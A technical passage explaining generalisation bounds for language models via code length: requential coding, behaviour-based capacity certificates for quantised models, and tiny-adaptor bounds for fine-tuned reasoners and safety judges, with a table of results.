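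A bound of 4.3 nats is about twice the training loss, while a model trained on its text only once has a measured generalisation gap close to zero. Counting parameters at 4 bits each therefore gives a non-vacuous but loose bound, and tightening it requires a description with fewer bits per weight.

The same paper tries to estimate the description length from the training curve, using the prequential regret that tracked the generalisation gap of image classifiers. For language models, this estimate grows only as the square root of the number of weights. It was still larger than the 4-bit count for the Pythia models, and the curves would cross at roughly 20 to 30 billion weights. The estimate is only a heuristic, because it comes with no code from which a receiver could recover the model.

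### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a valid, much shorter code. A prequential message must specify the exact training text, including everything about it that no model could predict. But a model trained on a different sample of equally good text would have been just as useful, so it is enough to transmit some suitable training text, which takes far fewer bits.

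The method uses two models. The student is the model that the code describes. The teacher has the same architecture and starting weights, trains on real text, and never leaves the sender. Sender and receiver agree in advance on the student's starting weights, its training procedure and a random seed. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The seed fixes all the random choices, so both sides can produce the same list.
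2. The sender goes through the list and accepts one candidate, following a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate, and the receiver regenerates the batch from it.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on the batch. The sender also trains the teacher on more real text.

After the last step the receiver has the student's final weights. The description of the student is the list of transmitted numbers.

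To illustrate the second part, suppose the student gives two texts a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4. The sender accepts the first text whenever it comes up, and the second only one time in three. The accepted text is then the first one with probability 3/4, as under the teacher. The KL divergence of the teacher from the student is only 0.19 bits, whereas transmitting a draw from the teacher in the ordinary way takes 0.81 bits. If teacher and student agree, the sender always accepts the first candidate drawn and has almost nothing to transmit.

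The cost of one step is at most the KL divergence plus a small overhead, which disappears in batches of half a million tokens. So the code length is, to a good approximation,

K ≈ sum over all steps of KL(teacher ‖ student).

Two refinements shorten the message. The teacher's weights are an average over recent steps, so the message doesn't have to encode random fluctuations. From time to time, the sender resets the teacher to the student's weights and trains it on real text until it regains its old loss, which usually leaves it closer to the student than before.

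Nobody has sent a large model this way, because the sender would have to generate about 2^KL candidates per batch, and at 1 bit per weight a batch takes roughly 26,000 bits. But a generalisation bound requires only that the code exists. Qiu and colleagues therefore skip the search and draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution as the search would, then add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They also prove that the actual message length would stay close to this sum, within about 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

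Tests of the requential code used models with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, on ordinary web text, web text split into single characters, and images written out pixel by pixel. The code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code, which was longer than the raw 32-bit weights. The requential code took less than 4 bits per weight on all three datasets.

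### Beating an error-free 4-bit count

Qiu and colleagues favoured parameter counting in their comparison by assuming that every weight could be rounded to 4 bits without losing accuracy, which no real method can do, and by applying the count to an ordinarily trained model rather than the student. At 20 tokens per weight, the requential bound was still smaller. When every model trained on the same 2 billion tokens, the 4-bit count was competitive only for small models that had far more data than they needed.

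Qiu and colleagues report a rate of about 1 bit per weight for compute-optimal models. At that rate, C is 0.035 and the three penalties in the bound total about 0.7 nats, compared with 2.2 nats for an error-free 4-bit count. For text split into characters, the penalties had fallen to 0.26 nats at 247 million weights, while uniform guessing among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.6 nats.

The more important difference is how the two methods scale. A 4-bit count always has 4 bits per weight, and no rounding method can store a weight in less than one. The requential code length per weight fell as a power of the model's size, excluding the smallest models. For a fixed target loss, larger models even had shorter codes in total. So did groups of up to eight models that average their predictions, although each additional model adds 77 million weights. If the power law continues, C and the guaranteed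 gap approach zero as models grow. The largest model tested had about a billion weights, so this is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude.

The length of the code also changes during training, even though the number of weights stays fixed. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew faster than the loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

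The guarantee covers the student, whose loss is close but not identical to the teacher's. Someone who already has a finished model can't measure its code length directly, as they could with rounded weights. They would have to distil the model into a new student, and the bound would hold for that student. The code also never shrinks during training, even if the model forgets something it learned early. The bound is the one for 20 tokens per parameter with a smaller C, so it has the same restriction to the contexts in the training data and the same smoothing.

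### Charging for behaviour instead of weights

If a model's internal numbers are rounded to a few digits, slightly changing a weight may leave the output exactly the same on every input, and a code that describes the two versions separately wastes bits. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) adds up the prior probabilities of all versions with the same loss on every input. If N of the 2^B possible files behave identically, describing their behaviour takes B − log₂ N bits.

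In six runs with small four-layer language models, this saved between 1,400 and 3,200 bits. The guaranteed loss was 0.63 to 0.67 bits per token with ordinary file compression and 0.60 to 0.66 with the new charge. The improvement is real but small, and it comes from models and data that the researchers chose so that they could check equivalence. They also proved that, in the output layer of GPT-2 with binary weights, one can flip 50,623 signs in any combination without changing any prediction on 23,735 contexts. These 50,623 bits are about one ten-thousandth of the size of GPT-2 small at 4 bits per weight.

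The equivalent versions also show which changes to a deployed model are harmless. For 27,550 selected output weights in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, the probability that any pattern of sign flips alters a prediction is at most 0.22%. This bound comes from tests on 8,192 held-out pieces of text, not from a code length.

### Fine-tuned models

In fine-tuning, the weights again far outnumber the examples. A company that adapts a model with 8 billion weights to its own task may have only a thousand labelled examples, so counting all the weights gives no useful bound. But the description only has to cover the change to the model, provided that the original model never saw those examples. Both of the following results rely on TinyLoRA, which reduces the change in a layer to as little as one number that scales a fixed random adjustment.

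Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models that learn from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model's answers are random, which the usual bound doesn't allow for, so they draw all the random numbers in advance, independently of the model. Each answer is then a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the weights. They first train a large adaptor by reinforcement learning, then distil it into a tiny one and round its weights. Only the tiny adaptor counts towards the bound, because the bound doesn't depend on how the adaptor was found.

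The tiny adaptors kept 84–97% of the performance of the large ones and were on average about 15,000 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. A guarantee above the original model's accuracy proves that fine-tuning improved accuracy on new questions.

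Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, did the same for judges, models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. With one 2-bit number per layer, the adaptor for a judge with 32 layers needs only 64 bits. Converting the rounded values back into weights also requires scales. A separate scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so they use one 16-bit scale for all layers, which brings the total to 80 bits. The next table gives their results for Qwen3Guard, a judge with 8 billion weights, at 95% confidence.

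| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error, ordinary adaptor | Test error, tiny adaptor | Bound, tiny adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The bounds for ordinary LoRA adaptors were all vacuous, even on BeaverTails, where their descriptions take between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The tiny adaptors have tight bounds when there are many examples, but on Egida the bound is more than twice the test error. They also make more mistakes than the ordinary ones. An 80-bit change leaves almost no room for memorising, so the certificate mostly measures how well the original judge already worked. The condition on the original model therefore matters, and with public datasets it can be difficult to rule out that its developers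 used some of the same examples.

Lamb and colleagues compared their code-length certificates with tests on held-out examples, setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When the held-out share was very small, the certificates were better by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out test became better when about 10% of the data was set aside on those two datasets, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two were always within 3 points of each other.

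For Egida, 10% of the data is 79 examples. The held-out test works for a model of any size, so the adaptor doesn't have to be tiny. If the ordinary adaptor, trained on the other 713 examples, still made mistakes on about 10% of the 79, the held-out bound would be about 20%, compared with 36% for the tiny adaptor's code-length certificate.
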